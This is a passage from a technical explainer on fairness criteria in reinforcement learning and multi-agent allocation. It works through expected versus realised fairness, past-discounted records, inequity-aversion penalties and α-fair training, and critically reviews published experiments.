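The last three policies have the same expected payoffs, so a criterion that uses only expected payoffs cannot distinguish them, even though their results are very different. The single toss always leaves one person with everything. Daily tosses usually end close to equal, but only 252 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences end exactly 5–5, and 34% end 7–3 or more unequal.

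Only alternation needs memory. An allocator can follow "always A", "always B" or "toss a coin" without knowing anything about earlier days, and the single toss merely picks between "always A" and "always B" before the start. To alternate, the allocator has to know who got yesterday's good. (A calendar would do here, since odd and even days carry the same information.)

The length of the period also affects whether a policy looks fair. Over one day, every policy gives one person everything. Over 100 days, daily coin tosses end exactly level in only 8% of runs, and the average gap is 8 goods, up from about 2.5 over 10 days. As a share of all the goods, though, the gap shrinks from 25% to 8%. The Jain index depends on shares, so it will typically improve over the longer period even as the gap in pounds, which affects what people can afford, widens.

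### Fair on average or fair in each run

Let $z$ be the payoff vector from one run and $W$ a welfare function. There are two ways to score a policy whose results vary:

$$W(\mathbb{E}[z]) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}[W(z)]$$

The welfare of expected returns (left), or "expected fairness", averages each person's payoff over many runs and then scores the averages. The expected welfare of realised returns (right), or "realised fairness", scores each run and then averages the scores. The last two columns of the table give both for the max-min criterion. The two measures are equal when $W$ is the plain total. For max-min, α-fairness and the generalised Gini function, expected fairness is always at least as high as realised fairness, and the difference shows how much a policy's expected fairness depends on luck evening out between runs.

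Expected fairness is the more common objective in research on learning with several rewards, according to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), which calls it "scalarised expected returns". Realised fairness, or "expected scalarised returns", is more common in game theory. Learning research favours expected fairness partly because the Q-learning target adds the current reward to the value of what follows, and a non-linear welfare function can't be split into such a sum. Cousins and colleagues maximise expected fairness, whereas Alamdari and colleagues score each history and average the scores. The same choice arises with an α-fair training objective or a constraint on an average.

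Economists call these "ex ante" and "ex post", but the second term has two meanings, so it is safer to print the formula. Chen and Long (2026), in *Randomized Online Fair Division*, use it for fairness in every outcome that could occur. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), a paper on where to site facilities, uses it for the average, over runs, of the worst-off person's cost.

Papers can also switch from one objective to the other. In the paper with the crop experiment, Siddique and colleagues argue that expected fairness is the right goal and report welfare scores calculated from average returns. But the training objective they derive is $\mathbb{E}[W(z)]$ minus a constant, which they wrongly treat as equivalent to expected fairness. With generalised Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the single coin toss scores 5 on expected fairness and 2 on realised fairness, while alternation scores 5 on both.

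Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, suggest that whether a designer should judge a policy by its average outcome or by each single outcome depends on how often the policy runs. A firm that processes thousands of videos a day can care about average delay and power use, but a patient goes through a course of treatment once and won't experience the average outcome. For fairness, though, repetition helps only if the same people come back. If A and B repeat the single toss every ten days for years, their shares of the total will tend to even out. Running a thousand housing lotteries, each for a different pair of applicants, doesn't help any particular loser. Expected fairness may still be the best available when two people have equal claims to one place.

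Mertens and colleagues also show how far the policies can diverge. In their simulation, three workers share three tasks involving a toxic substance over a 30-day month. The most dangerous task gives the most skilled worker an average daily dose of 17.5 units and the least skilled worker 56. A policy trained on realised monthly doses rotated all three workers and kept them near the monthly threshold of 400. A policy trained on expected doses rotated the two more skilled workers and, in the paper's word, "sacrificed" the third. Averaging may not fully explain this difference. The objective adds up three S-shaped safety scores, so letting one worker's score fall can raise the total. Each criterion also had its own training algorithm and only three seeds.

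Realised fairness is harder to guarantee than expected fairness. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) studies an allocator that learns people's values one at a time and must fix each person's share of a single unit before seeing the next value. It compares this allocator with a "prophet" who sees all the values in advance. If the allocator knows the probability distribution of each value, it can always achieve half of the prophet's expected fairness, for any α. For realised fairness with α above 1, the best possible guarantee with $n$ people is $1/n$ of the prophet's fairness, which an equal split already achieves.

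Fairness in every possible outcome can be impossible to guarantee. Chen and Long consider goods that arrive one by one, with values that the allocator learns only on arrival. Giving everything to one randomly chosen person is envy-free in expectation, but no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of EF1 in every outcome. Alternation achieved EF1 over the ten days because every good was worth the same. Chen and Long instead study guarantees that hold with high probability. For two people, no algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of EF1 with probability above 75%, and this limit falls towards 50% as the number of people grows. They get a stronger result for a weaker standard, which requires each person's share plus one extra good to reach $1/n$ of the total value, where $n$ is the number of people. For large groups, their algorithm gives everyone about 38% of that standard with probability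 close to 1.

A probability is also a practical way to fill the fourth blank. Under daily tosses, both people get at least two of the ten goods in 97.9% of runs, so the policy meets a rule that requires this in 95% of runs. It fails if the rule requires at least four goods each in 95% of runs, because both people get that many in 65.6% of runs.

### Why the fairest policy may be random

In ordinary reinforcement learning, there is always a policy that never randomises and is optimal from every starting state. Cousins and colleagues use small examples to show that when the objective is expected fairness, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on the starting state.

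Their simplest example has one state and two actions. One action gives the two beneficiaries (1, 0) and the other gives (0, 1). A policy that always takes the same action leaves one beneficiary with nothing, so its max-min score is 0. Among policies that use the same probabilities at every step, the best one chooses each action with probability 1/2, as in the daily tosses.

Suppose the first beneficiary receives a head start of 1 before the choices begin. With a discount factor of 0.9, a good at every later step is worth 9 in total, and the best policy gives the first beneficiary each good with probability 4/9. The first beneficiary's expected return is then 1 + 9 × 4/9 = 5, and the second's is 9 × 5/9 = 5. With no head start, the best probability is 1/2. With a head start of 9 or more, the second beneficiary should get every good. The best probabilities therefore depend on the head start,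 even though the decision is the same in each case.

The designer has to decide when the process begins. Cousins and colleagues point out that resetting the start at every step disregards any earlier head start, so the policy never compensates for it. If the start is never reset, the policy keeps favouring the other beneficiary long after the original advantage should have stopped mattering. One compromise is to run the policy for an episode before choosing again, but the designer must then decide how long an episode should be.

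Nobody can therefore judge a single action fair or unfair in isolation. A log showing that Ana got the 7.15 job could come from a fair lottery or from a rule that always favours her. The evidence has to include the probabilities, or enough repeated decisions to estimate them.

Randomness can also disrupt training. A standard planning method improves a policy by repeatedly picking the best action given the current estimates. In the two-action example, if the method starts from "always the first beneficiary" with a discount factor of at least 0.5, it alternates indefinitely between that policy and "always the second". If a training run keeps switching who gets everything, this kind of overcorrection is one possible cause to check.

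### When fairness depends on history

Alamdari and colleagues compare two ways to deliver 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. In one, country A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B gets 20,000 in each of the last two. In the other, each country gets 10,000 every month. Each country receives 40,000 doses under either plan, so comparing only the final totals doesn't distinguish the plans, even though early doses may save more lives.

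Fairness can be assessed at the end of the process (long-term), at regular intervals (periodic), at every step (anytime), or at moments set by some event, such as each millionth dose (bounded). If the score adds up, at each monthly check, the running total of whichever country has received less so far, the staggered plan scores 0 + 0 + 20,000 + 40,000 = 60,000 and the even plan scores 100,000.

A separate welfare score for each date doesn't show who was behind. In the ten-day example, strict alternation puts A ahead on every odd day and never puts B ahead. If the order A, B, B, A is repeated instead, they take turns being ahead. A daily check of the lower total gives both orders the same score. Alamdari and colleagues offer a measure that distinguishes them. It adds up over time each person's differences from the average, letting leads and lags cancel, then squares each person's sum and adds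 the squares to get the penalty. The penalty is 12.5 for strict alternation and 0.5 for the other order.

An agent that must act on history needs a record of it. In one experiment, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps, and each of five customers is at the counter 80% of the time. A doughnut allocated to an absent customer is wasted. The reward is the sum over customers of $\ln(1 + \text{doughnuts so far})$. The learning agents differ in what they remember: full counts, counts minus the smallest count, counts that reset to zero whenever all customers' counts are equal, or whatever a recurrent neural network, which has its own internal memory, learns to keep.

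FairQCM keeps full counts. Because the rule for updating them is known, the algorithm can take one real event, such as customer 3 receiving a doughnut, and work out what the reward would have been had the earlier counts been different. At each step, it adds as many as 32 of these variations to its training data. Over ten runs per method, FairQCM reached higher welfare than the alternatives, and a version of it also performed best in the lending simulation.

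A policy can also take each beneficiary's accrued reward from the record as an input. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which two beneficiaries have accrued 10 and 0. One action would add (0, 10) and the other (5, 5). With Gini weights of 0.8 on the smaller reward and 0.2 on the larger, the future rewards alone score 2 and 5, which favours the even split. Including the accrued rewards gives totals of (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so the action that adds (0, 10) is fairer.

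They tested three algorithms on protecting two species, gathering three resources and advertising seven products, with five seeds. The first does not use accrued rewards, the second does, and the third also randomises. In the species task, using accrued rewards produced more even results and higher welfare, and randomising helped further. They also report hypervolume, which measures the range of good trade-offs available rather than fairness. In resource gathering, it rose from 16.9 to 20.4 with accrued rewards and to 24.4 with randomisation. In advertising, the three algorithms' hypervolumes were within 0.2 of each other with a spread of about 2.4, so they did not clearly differ.

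A policy with memory can do at least as well as one without, but it doesn't always do better. Cousins and colleagues cite a result that, for expected fairness from a known starting state, some randomised policy without memory is as good as any policy. Memory can still improve on a memoryless policy that doesn't randomise. It also matters for realised fairness, because taking turns gives more even outcomes than tossing a coin each day.

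Siddique and colleagues try an approach on the crops that leaves a trained policy unchanged and adds a second network. This network takes the current state and the accrued rewards, and estimates how much each action would add to welfare. The system then shifts the original policy's action probabilities towards the actions with higher estimates. In the table, both fairness methods start from PPO, and the figures are averages over five seeds.

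| Method | Total reward | Lowest crop | Highest crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on the total | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| The same policy, adjusted at run time | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| PPO, trained on generalised Gini welfare | 483 | 52 | 203 |

The adjustment raised the total but left the lowest crop at practically nothing. Retraining for fairness helped the lowest crop far more but reduced the total by about a third. This is probably because a small adjustment to a policy that hardly ever visits the other crops doesn't change its behavior much.

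### Keeping the record from growing

Running totals have no upper limit. In a system that never stops, an agent will eventually meet totals that it never saw in training. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose letting old payoffs fade. At each step, a person's record $Z_t$ is

$$Z_t = \gamma_p Z_{t-1} + u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the latest payoff and $\gamma_p$, between 0 and 1, is the past-discount factor. At $\gamma_p = 1$ the record is the full total, and at 0 it is only the latest payoff. For anything below 1, the record can never exceed the largest possible payoff divided by $1-\gamma_p$. If payoffs are at most 1 and $\gamma_p$ is 0.99, the limit is 100, however long the system runs. The weight on an old payoff halves every 69 steps. At 0.9, the limit is 10 and the half-life is 6.6 steps.

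In Kumar and Yeoh's main experiment, an allocator gives two goods per step to ten agents. Eight agents value a good at anything from 0 to 1, and two always value it at 0.8 or more, so an allocator that ignores the past keeps choosing those two. Kumar and Yeoh trained PPO for a million steps in each condition, with episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps and ten runs each, and scored every version on undiscounted totals. Allocators that used full totals did well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they were no fairer than allocators with no memory. Allocators that used discounted records kept inequality low at every episode length. A discount factor of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, while max-min needed 0.99.

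This is good evidence that fading records are easier to learn from, but weaker evidence that full records can't work. A million steps cover only 100 of the longest episodes, and Kumar and Yeoh note that in some cases the full-record agents seemed to be catching up when training stopped. An allocator can also keep the record small without discounting. If every good is worth the same and the criterion is max-min, only the gaps between people matter, so the allocator can subtract the smallest total from everyone's. The record then stays small as long as the gaps do.

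### What discounting the past forgives

Kumar and Yeoh motivate discounting with the example of a latecomer. Alice is alone for ten steps, and then Bob joins. Each step has one good worth 1, and the allocator gives it to whoever has the lower record. If the records are full totals, Bob gets the next ten goods, which may seem hard on Alice, who took nothing from him. With a discount factor of $\gamma_p = 0.9$, Alice's record is 6.5 rather than 10 when Bob arrives, and it keeps fading. Bob gets five goods in a row, and then the two alternate. Alice permanently stays five or six goods ahead, although their discounted records are roughly equal.

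That result may be sensible if Bob was absent for the first ten steps. If he was there all along and the system ignored him, the payoffs, records and later allocations would be exactly the same, but the discount would cancel half of what the system owed him. The formula doesn't distinguish absence from neglect, so the specification has to, for example by starting each person's record when they join.

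Kumar and Yeoh support discounting with psychological evidence that people become more forgiving over time. That may explain why discounting would feel acceptable, but it doesn't show that a debt gets smaller with age, and forgiveness is normally up to the person who lost out.

The discount factor is also hard to interpret until it is converted into hours. The couriers' system dispatches every five minutes, or 48 times a shift. With a factor of 0.9, a payoff has half its weight after 33 minutes and less than 1% after one shift, so Chloe's bad Monday counts for almost nothing by Tuesday evening. With 0.99, it keeps 62% of its weight after one shift and 9% after five. If Chloe pays rent monthly, both factors discount past payoffs too quickly. Continuing neglect stays visible because each new round adds to the gap in the records, but a bad spell that has ended fades even if no one has made up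 for it.

A firm can, however, train and run its agents on a discounted record while also keeping undiscounted totals and the dates on which each courier was available for work. This means storing a few numbers per courier, and it lets an auditor check periods longer than the agents' memory covers.

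## Writing fairness into the reward or the objective

Agents learn only from their training signal, so a fairness specification affects them only if developers build it into that signal. Developers can subtract a penalty for inequality from the agents' ordinary rewards, or they can replace the sum of returns with a welfare function. A penalty is easy to add to existing code, but agents can often reduce it by making a better-off agent worse off.

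### Penalties for being ahead or behind

*Inequity aversion*, an idea from economics, is a dislike of unequal outcomes, including those in one's own favour. In the usual formula, agent $i$'s reward $r_i$ becomes

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{a}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{b}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \max(e_i - e_j, 0)$$

where $e_i$ is a record of what agent $i$ has earned so far, $a$ sets the penalty for being behind and $b$ sets the penalty for being ahead.

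*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) tested both penalties as ways to increase cooperation, rather than to divide rewards evenly, in games where each agent gains by leaving the work to others. In one game, CleanUp, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if someone goes off to clean a river. In groups of five agents with the penalty for being ahead, two agents cleaned consistently and the group collected a large total. This penalty worked only when enough agents had it, and its benefit disappeared when the experimenters delayed it. The penalty for being behind worked even when few agents had it, because those agents punished free-riding when it happened.

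The courier example shows how such a penalty affects learning. Suppose that $a$ is 0, $b$ is 0.5, and the records are plain running totals. Ana has earned £30 and the other two couriers £40 each. A £6 job still leaves her behind them, so there is no penalty and her agent's reward is 6. If she had already earned £50, the same job would put her £16 ahead of each of them, so the penalty would be 8 and the reward −2.

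In a Markov game, the reward depends only on the current state and the agents' actions. Here, it also depends on earlier earnings. If Ana's agent doesn't observe those earnings, the same situation can produce different rewards, and the agent can learn only their average. That average depends on how often Ana is ahead, which keeps changing as all three agents learn. For this reason, Xu and colleagues object that history-based rewards break the game's *stationarity*, the requirement that its rules stay fixed. Adding everyone's earnings to the state fixes this, but each agent then needs the other couriers' earnings at run time.

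The penalty can also lead an agent to turn down a job that no other agent is near enough to take. When Ana is £10 ahead, taking the £6 job brings a reward of −2 in that round, which is better than the −5 for waiting. But the extra £6 adds £3 to her agent's penalty in that round and in every later round until the others catch up. After three rounds the added penalties exceed the fee, so her agent can learn to wait.

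Jiang and Lu's Fair-Efficient Network (FEN, 2019) also uses a reward based on past payoffs. Each agent has a controller that switches between one sub-policy trained for efficiency and others that explore fairer behaviour. The controller's reward rises with the group's payoffs and falls as the agent's own payoff moves further from the average. Agents can estimate that average by exchanging figures with their neighbours.

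### A bonus for even journeys

A team at MIT used a bonus instead of a penalty. Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated vehicles to spread out over a set of goals, one vehicle to each, while travelling similar distances. Their fairness score is

$$F = \frac{\mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is the average distance travelled so far, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation (how widely the distances vary), and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. At each step, every agent receives a fairness reward of $\lambda \tanh(F - \tau_0)$. The function tanh flattens out, so very high scores bring little extra reward, while $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward and $\tau_0$ the score at which it turns positive.

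During training, each agent also received a reward for approaching an assigned goal. The efficient assignment minimised the total distance, and the fair assignment minimised the longest distance any agent had to travel. After training, the agents had no assignments and chose goals based on what they could observe. Aloor and colleagues trained each model with three agents and tested it with three to ten. The table gives median fairness scores, then the total distance, over 100 test episodes.

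| Agents | Efficient assignment | Fair assignment | Fair assignment plus fairness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.86; 4.08 | 2.11; 4.06 | 2.09; 4.04 |
| 5 | 1.36; 5.47 | 1.58; 5.81 | 1.71; 5.60 |
| 7 | 1.16; 7.40 | 1.35; 7.64 | 1.40; 8.12 |
| 10 | 1.05; 10.04 | 1.30; 10.58 | 1.30; 11.68 |

Compared with the efficient assignment, the full method raised the fairness score by an average of 21% and the distance by 7%. Most of the fairness gain came from the fair assignment, which alone raised the score by about 17% and the distance by less than 4%. With ten agents, the fairness reward added 10% to the distance without raising the score.

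The fairness score can rise when vehicles take needless detours. If two vehicles travel 2 and 4 units, the average is 3, the standard deviation is 1, and the score is about 3. If both take a detour of 2 units, the score rises to about 5, although both are worse off. If only the first takes the detour, the distances are equal and the score becomes very large. Aloor and colleagues saw similar behaviour in crowded scenes, where agents loitered near the goals to even out the distances and collect the fairness reward. When the scenes also had walls, the model trained on randomly assigned goals had the highest fairness score, but its agents travelled further and many more of them failed to reach a goal.

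The fairness reward also depends on how far the agents have already travelled. Each agent observes its own position and speed, the nearest goals and its neighbours, but not these distances, so it can't tell whether a detour will raise or lower the reward.

### What parity cost in the berry game

La Malfa and colleagues put a penalty for differences between groups into PPO's training objective, and call the result Fair-PPO. For group parity, the published version of the objective is

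$$L_{\text{PPO}} - \lambda\left( w_{\text{past}}\,|\bar G_1 - \bar G_0| + w_{\text{future}}\,|\bar V_1 - \bar V_0| \right)$$

Here $\bar G_1$ and $\bar G_0$ are the average total rewards of the two groups in the last episode, and $\bar V_1$ and $\bar V_0$ are the average returns that the agents' value networks predict from the current state. The first term penalises a gap that has already opened, and the second penalises one that the networks expect. (The 2025 preprint prints a plus sign before the penalty. In a formula to be maximised, that would reward inequality.)

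In the test game, some agents prefer red berries and others blue. They plant and ripen bushes of their preferred colour, eat the berries, and get in the way of agents with the other preference. Half the agents in each group can move every step and the other half only every second step, and this slowness is the sensitive attribute. La Malfa and colleagues trained separate policies for fast and slow agents, and varied each of the two weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, giving 25 combinations. In the preprint, they trained each version for 1,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

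The table shows six of the resulting policies. The first four are the fairest by group parity, and the last two come from versions trained for counterfactual fairness. The changes in reward are relative to ordinary PPO. The fourth column is calculated from those changes, assuming that slow agents earned 80 for every 100 that fast agents earned under ordinary PPO.

| Weights (past, future) | Fast agents' reward | Slow agents' reward | Slow agents' earnings per 100 for fast agents | Reported unfairness |
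|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (0, 0.25) | −56% | −53% | 85 | 0.23 |
| Parity (0.5, 0.5) | −52% | −50% | 83 | 0.26 |
| Parity (1, 1) | −47% | −47% | 80 | 0.29 |
| Parity (0.25, 0.25) | −45% | −44% | 81 | 0.29 |
| Counterfactual (1, 1) | −38% | −42% | 75 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual (0, 0.75) | +5% | +18% | 90 | 0.41 |

Under the fairest parity policy, fast agents lost 56% of their reward and slow agents lost 53%. Whether this made the outcome fairer depends on the measure. Suppose the two groups start with payoffs of 100 and 80, and training halves both. The absolute gap falls by 50%, from 20 to 10, but slow agents still earn 80% as much as fast ones, so a measure normalised by average earnings would show no change.

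With the same starting payoffs, losses of 56% and 53% leave 44 and 37.6. The gap shrinks by 68%, but the slow agents' payoff rises only from 80% to 85% of the fast agents' payoff. Most of the apparent gain comes from everyone being poorer. In the third row, both groups lost the same 47%, so their relative positions didn't change, yet this policy still ranks among the four fairest.

The preprint defines disparity as a difference in rewards. It doesn't explain the scale of its unfairness scores, but the figures are consistent with an absolute measure. If ordinary PPO scored about 0.55, cutting every reward by 47% would lower the score to 0.29, the score reported for the third policy. The best score, 0.23, would then be 58% lower than PPO's, in line with the reduction of up to 50–60% that La Malfa and colleagues report.

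The counterfactual policies make the problem clearer. The last policy in the table raised both groups' rewards, and raised the slow agents' rewards more. The second-to-last policy lowered both groups' rewards and left slow agents further behind in relative terms, but the reported score rates it as much fairer, at 0.25 against 0.41 for the last policy.

La Malfa and colleagues present the similar losses as a strength, since Fair-PPO doesn't place the burden on the fast agents alone. But the penalty was supposed to help the slow agents, and they lost half their reward. Training produced what Parfit called levelling down, which can happen even if nobody believes that equal poverty is an improvement. An absolute gap gets smaller when both groups earn less, and it may be easier for agents to learn to earn less than to learn how to help the slow ones. A developer can detect levelling down by checking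 whether the gap shrinks while the worse-off group's payoff falls, but only if the results include each group's payoff before and after.

### Heavier penalties and fairer policies

In the preprint, neither fairness nor cost showed a clear trend as the penalty weights increased. The parity policy with both weights at 1 was less fair than the one with weights of 0 and 0.25, and it had a lower cost. A developer therefore can't choose a weight in advance and rely on it to deliver a given level of parity. If the developer instead tries all 25 combinations and reports the best one, its score will probably be partly due to luck, so it needs to be retested on episodes that weren't used to choose it.

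The formula may partly explain the missing trend. PPO adjusts a policy by following the *gradient*, the direction that raises the objective fastest. The rewards from a finished episode are fixed numbers, and subtracting a fixed number from an objective doesn't change its gradient. If the code follows the printed formula, the past term can't change the policy. The future term can change the networks' predictions, but training could bring two predictions closer without changing what any agent earns. The penalty has to enter the agents' rewards, or the estimates of how good each action was, to influence behaviour.

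Yet the preprint lists a policy for conditional parity, trained with only the past term, whose groups earned 57% and 55% less than under ordinary PPO. Either the code uses the past gap in a way the formula doesn't show, or training runs differ greatly for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

The version of the paper published in 2026 somewhat supports the second explanation. La Malfa and colleagues normalise both parts of the penalty, test on 500 episodes, and add a simulated hospital that receives 300 patients a day. Three learning agents send patients to wards, assign escorts and move doctors. The beneficiaries are the patients, some of whom have impairments that slow them down. The fairest Fair-PPO policy treated 69 patients a day with a disparity of 5.31, and ordinary PPO treated 106 with a disparity of 6.83. But alongside its figures for conditional parity, the paper reports that ordinary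 PPO treated only 64 patients a day. The two results for ordinary PPO thus differ by 42 patients a day, more than the difference of 37 attributed to the penalty. Training each setting with several seeds would show how much of the effect is real.

The normalised penalty also doesn't answer the question about the results, because the published paper still measures disparity as an absolute difference between group averages. SOTO, an algorithm that trains on a welfare function, treated 240 patients a day in the same hospital with a disparity of 9.10. As a rough check, dividing each disparity by the number of patients treated gives 0.077 for the fairest Fair-PPO policy, 0.064 for ordinary PPO and 0.038 for SOTO, which reverses the ranking.

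FEN shows the opposite weakness in the published berry game. It had the lowest disparity between fast and slow agents, but also the lowest average reward and the most unequal division among individuals. Its agents learned to eat berries until the supply ran out. In the navigation task, only 10% of its agents reached a goal. Both results come from other researchers' adaptations of FEN, so they may understate how well it performs in the settings it was designed for.

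### Replacing the sum with a welfare function

If a welfare function rises whenever one agent gains and no other loses, making everyone worse off never raises the score, although training can still get stuck at a poor result.

SOTO, which Zimmer and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives each agent two policies. The self-oriented policy maximises the agent's own return, and the team-oriented policy maximises a welfare function. The agent uses the self-oriented policy often early in training and less later, so it learns to increase its own return before it learns to increase welfare.

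*Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) introduces FAPPO, which trains independent PPO agents directly on the generalised Gini function, without a second policy. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. As long as Chloe has the least and Ana the most, a small gain for Chloe counts three times as much in training as the same gain for Ana, however large the gap between them.

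The tests of FAPPO used a small grid world with three agents and a game called Matthew effect, where ten agents hunt three ghosts and each catch makes an agent bigger and faster. In both, FAPPO had the highest total reward and the most even rewards of the methods compared, including FEN and SOTO. However, the paper states that FAPPO approximates each agent's reward with the team reward. If that means every agent gets the same number, all returns are equal and cannot be ranked. Anyone who reuses the method should check that the code keeps a separate return for each agent.

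### How α-fair HAPPO works

Xu and colleagues train on α-fairness, with two algorithms called α-fair HAPPO and α-fair HATRPO. The "HA" stands for heterogeneous agents, which means that each agent has its own policy network. The agents share one objective:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[\sum_i U_\alpha\big(\nu + V_i(s_0)\big)\right]$$

Here $V_i(s_0)$ is agent $i$'s expected return from the starting state $s_0$, and $\nu$ is a small constant (0.1 in the experiments) that keeps the sum positive. Each round of training has four steps.

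1. The agents run their current policies and record what happens. For each agent, a separate network estimates the expected return $V_i$.
2. The algorithm computes each agent's *advantage* $A_i$, which measures how much better the joint action was for that agent than its average result from the same state.
3. It combines the advantages into one number, dividing each by that agent's expected return to the power α:

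$$A_F = \sum_i \frac{A_i}{\big(\nu + V_i(s_0)\big)^{\alpha}}$$

4. The agents update their policies one at a time, in random order, to make actions with a high $A_F$ more likely. Each update takes into account the changes that earlier agents have just made. HAPPO limits the size of an update by clipping, as PPO does, and HATRPO sets a direct limit on how far the action probabilities can move.

The division in the third step comes from the slope of the welfare function, which at $x$ is $x^{-\alpha}$.

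Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have expected returns of 10, 6 and 2, and a joint action would raise Ana's by 1 and lower Chloe's by 0.5. The plain sum of these changes is +0.5, so ordinary training would encourage the action. With α = 1, and ignoring the small constant, the fair advantage is 1/10 − 0.5/2 = −0.15, so training discourages it. The fair advantage changes sign when α is about 0.43.

These weights depend on expected returns from the start of an episode rather than on what has happened during it. The agents' rewards therefore remain ordinary fees, which avoids the problem with history-based rewards. However, the method aims only at expected fairness. If bad luck leaves Chloe with no earnings by nine o'clock, her weight stays the same.

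### The guarantee and its limits

Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the algorithm never lowers the fair objective from one round to the next, and that the objective converges. They also prove that the joint policies the algorithm approaches are *Nash equilibria*, in which no agent could raise the shared objective by changing its own policy alone.

The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, positive rewards with an upper limit, and policies that give every action some chance of being chosen. Each agent must also observe the full state, which Ana's agent does not. Requiring positive rewards is also restrictive, since many systems penalize agents for fuel use or delay.

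The idealised algorithm also changes policies far too slowly to be usable. It subtracts a penalty for any change in the action probabilities, multiplied by a factor that the proof determines. For three agents with α = 1, ν = 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99, and no advantage larger than 1, that factor is about 13 million. The practical versions instead use ordinary clipping or a fixed limit, along with neural-network estimates, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them.

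A Nash equilibrium can still be unfair. Suppose Ana always works the station and Chloe always works the suburbs. Swapping places every other evening would raise the fair objective, but if only Chloe's agent changes its policy, both couriers wait at the station and nobody covers the suburbs. Since neither agent can raise the objective by itself, training can stop at the unfair arrangement.

### Results in CleanUp and CommonHarvest

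Xu and colleagues tested α values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in CleanUp and in CommonHarvest, where apples regrow only near other apples and greedy agents can wipe out the supply. They measured the total number of apples eaten and the *Gini index*, which is 0 when everyone eats the same amount and rises towards 1 as inequality grows.

In CommonHarvest, the fair algorithms seemed to collect slightly more apples than the same algorithms trained on the sum, with a lower Gini index. Higher values of α generally gave more equal results, except for HAPPO at 1.5. In CleanUp, higher α again gave more equal results, but the fair algorithms collected only minimally more apples.

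The strongest competing algorithm was a fair version of MAPPO from the same group's earlier paper, *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*. It uses a similar weighting but has no such guarantee. It matched α-fair HATRPO on both measures in CommonHarvest and seemed to beat both new algorithms in CleanUp, so the proof brought no visible practical benefit in these games. The published curves show variation over time within training rather than between seeds, so small differences are weak evidence.

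In the earlier paper, teams of seven agents played CleanUp in 100-step episodes, trained on either the sum of returns or proportional fairness (α = 1). The team trained on proportional fairness eventually ate about 120 apples per episode, while the team trained on the sum ate about 40. Only two agents in the team trained on the sum learned to harvest, and its Gini index was near 0.8.

No fair policy can collect more apples than the policy that maximizes the total, so the team trained on the sum must have learned a suboptimal policy. The paper's explanation is that each agent receives credit for apples that others eat, regardless of what it does, so it has trouble learning which of its own actions help. Dividing by expected returns reduces the credit that an agent gets from successful teammates. Other runs fit this explanation, since agents that gave their teammates' results 70% of the weight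 of their own ate more apples than agents that weighted everyone equally. The paper also notes that seven agents put little pressure on the supply of apples, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the resource is scarce.

Training became unstable when α was above 1. An agent with an expected return of 0 has a divisor of only $0.1^\alpha$, so it counts about 100 times as much as an agent with an expected return of 10 when α = 1, and about 1,000 times as much when α = 1.5. If the weakest agent explores badly, errors in its estimates dominate everyone's updates. In CleanUp, α-fair HAPPO at α = 1.5 had sharp drops in the number of apples eaten. Smaller updates help somewhat. For HATRPO at α = 1.5 in that game, Xu and colleagues cut the limit on each update to a tenth of its usual size.

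## Writing envy-freeness into rewards and constraints

Measuring envy among three couriers requires a three-by-three table of how much each courier values each share. Ordinary training code already produces the diagonal entries, which are the payoffs couriers received from their own shares. The other six entries are the values couriers would have placed on shares they didn't receive, and with thirty couriers there are 870 of them. A developer has to estimate these entries before training can reduce envy.

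The inequity-aversion penalty avoids this problem by comparing payoffs, so it reduces inequality rather than envy. Some papers also use "envy" to mean inequality. *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (2023) calls a policy "envy-free" if it has similar value for different groups, a form of group parity.

### Swapping goods, positions and policies

Giving Ana "Ben's share" could mean giving her his job, his location in town or his whole way of working, and each requires a separate estimate of its value to her.

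| Swap | From a learned Q-function | From fresh simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Look up Ana's value for Ben's action | Exchange one pair of actions, then let the shift continue |
| Positions | Evaluate Ana's agent as if she stood where Ben stands | Exchange starting places and rerun the shift |
| Whole policies | Learn a new Q-function for Ben's policy with Ana's rewards | Run Ana on Ben's policy for the whole shift |

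Measuring envy by swapping goods takes the least computation. In the earlier example with a central arbitrator, Ben got job 1, Ana got job 2 and Chloe waited. Ana's agent valued job 1 at 12 and job 2 at 9, so by these figures she envies Ben by 3. Chloe envies Ben by 3 and Ana by 2, and Ben envies nobody. All three agents value job 1 most, so no assignment in that round avoids envy.

These figures have two limitations. A Q-value includes fees that the agent expects later, so adding up the gaps over a shift would count the same fees many times. Ana's agent also learned its value for job 1 from rounds in which the other couriers acted as usual, so the figure of 12 doesn't account for Ben taking job 2 in a real swap.

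A central evaluator that scores joint actions can do better. *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning* (2020) describes a common use of one, which varies a single agent's action while holding the others' fixed. To estimate envy, a developer would exchange two agents' actions instead:

$$E_{ij}(s) = Q_i(s, u^{i \leftrightarrow j}) - Q_i(s, u)$$

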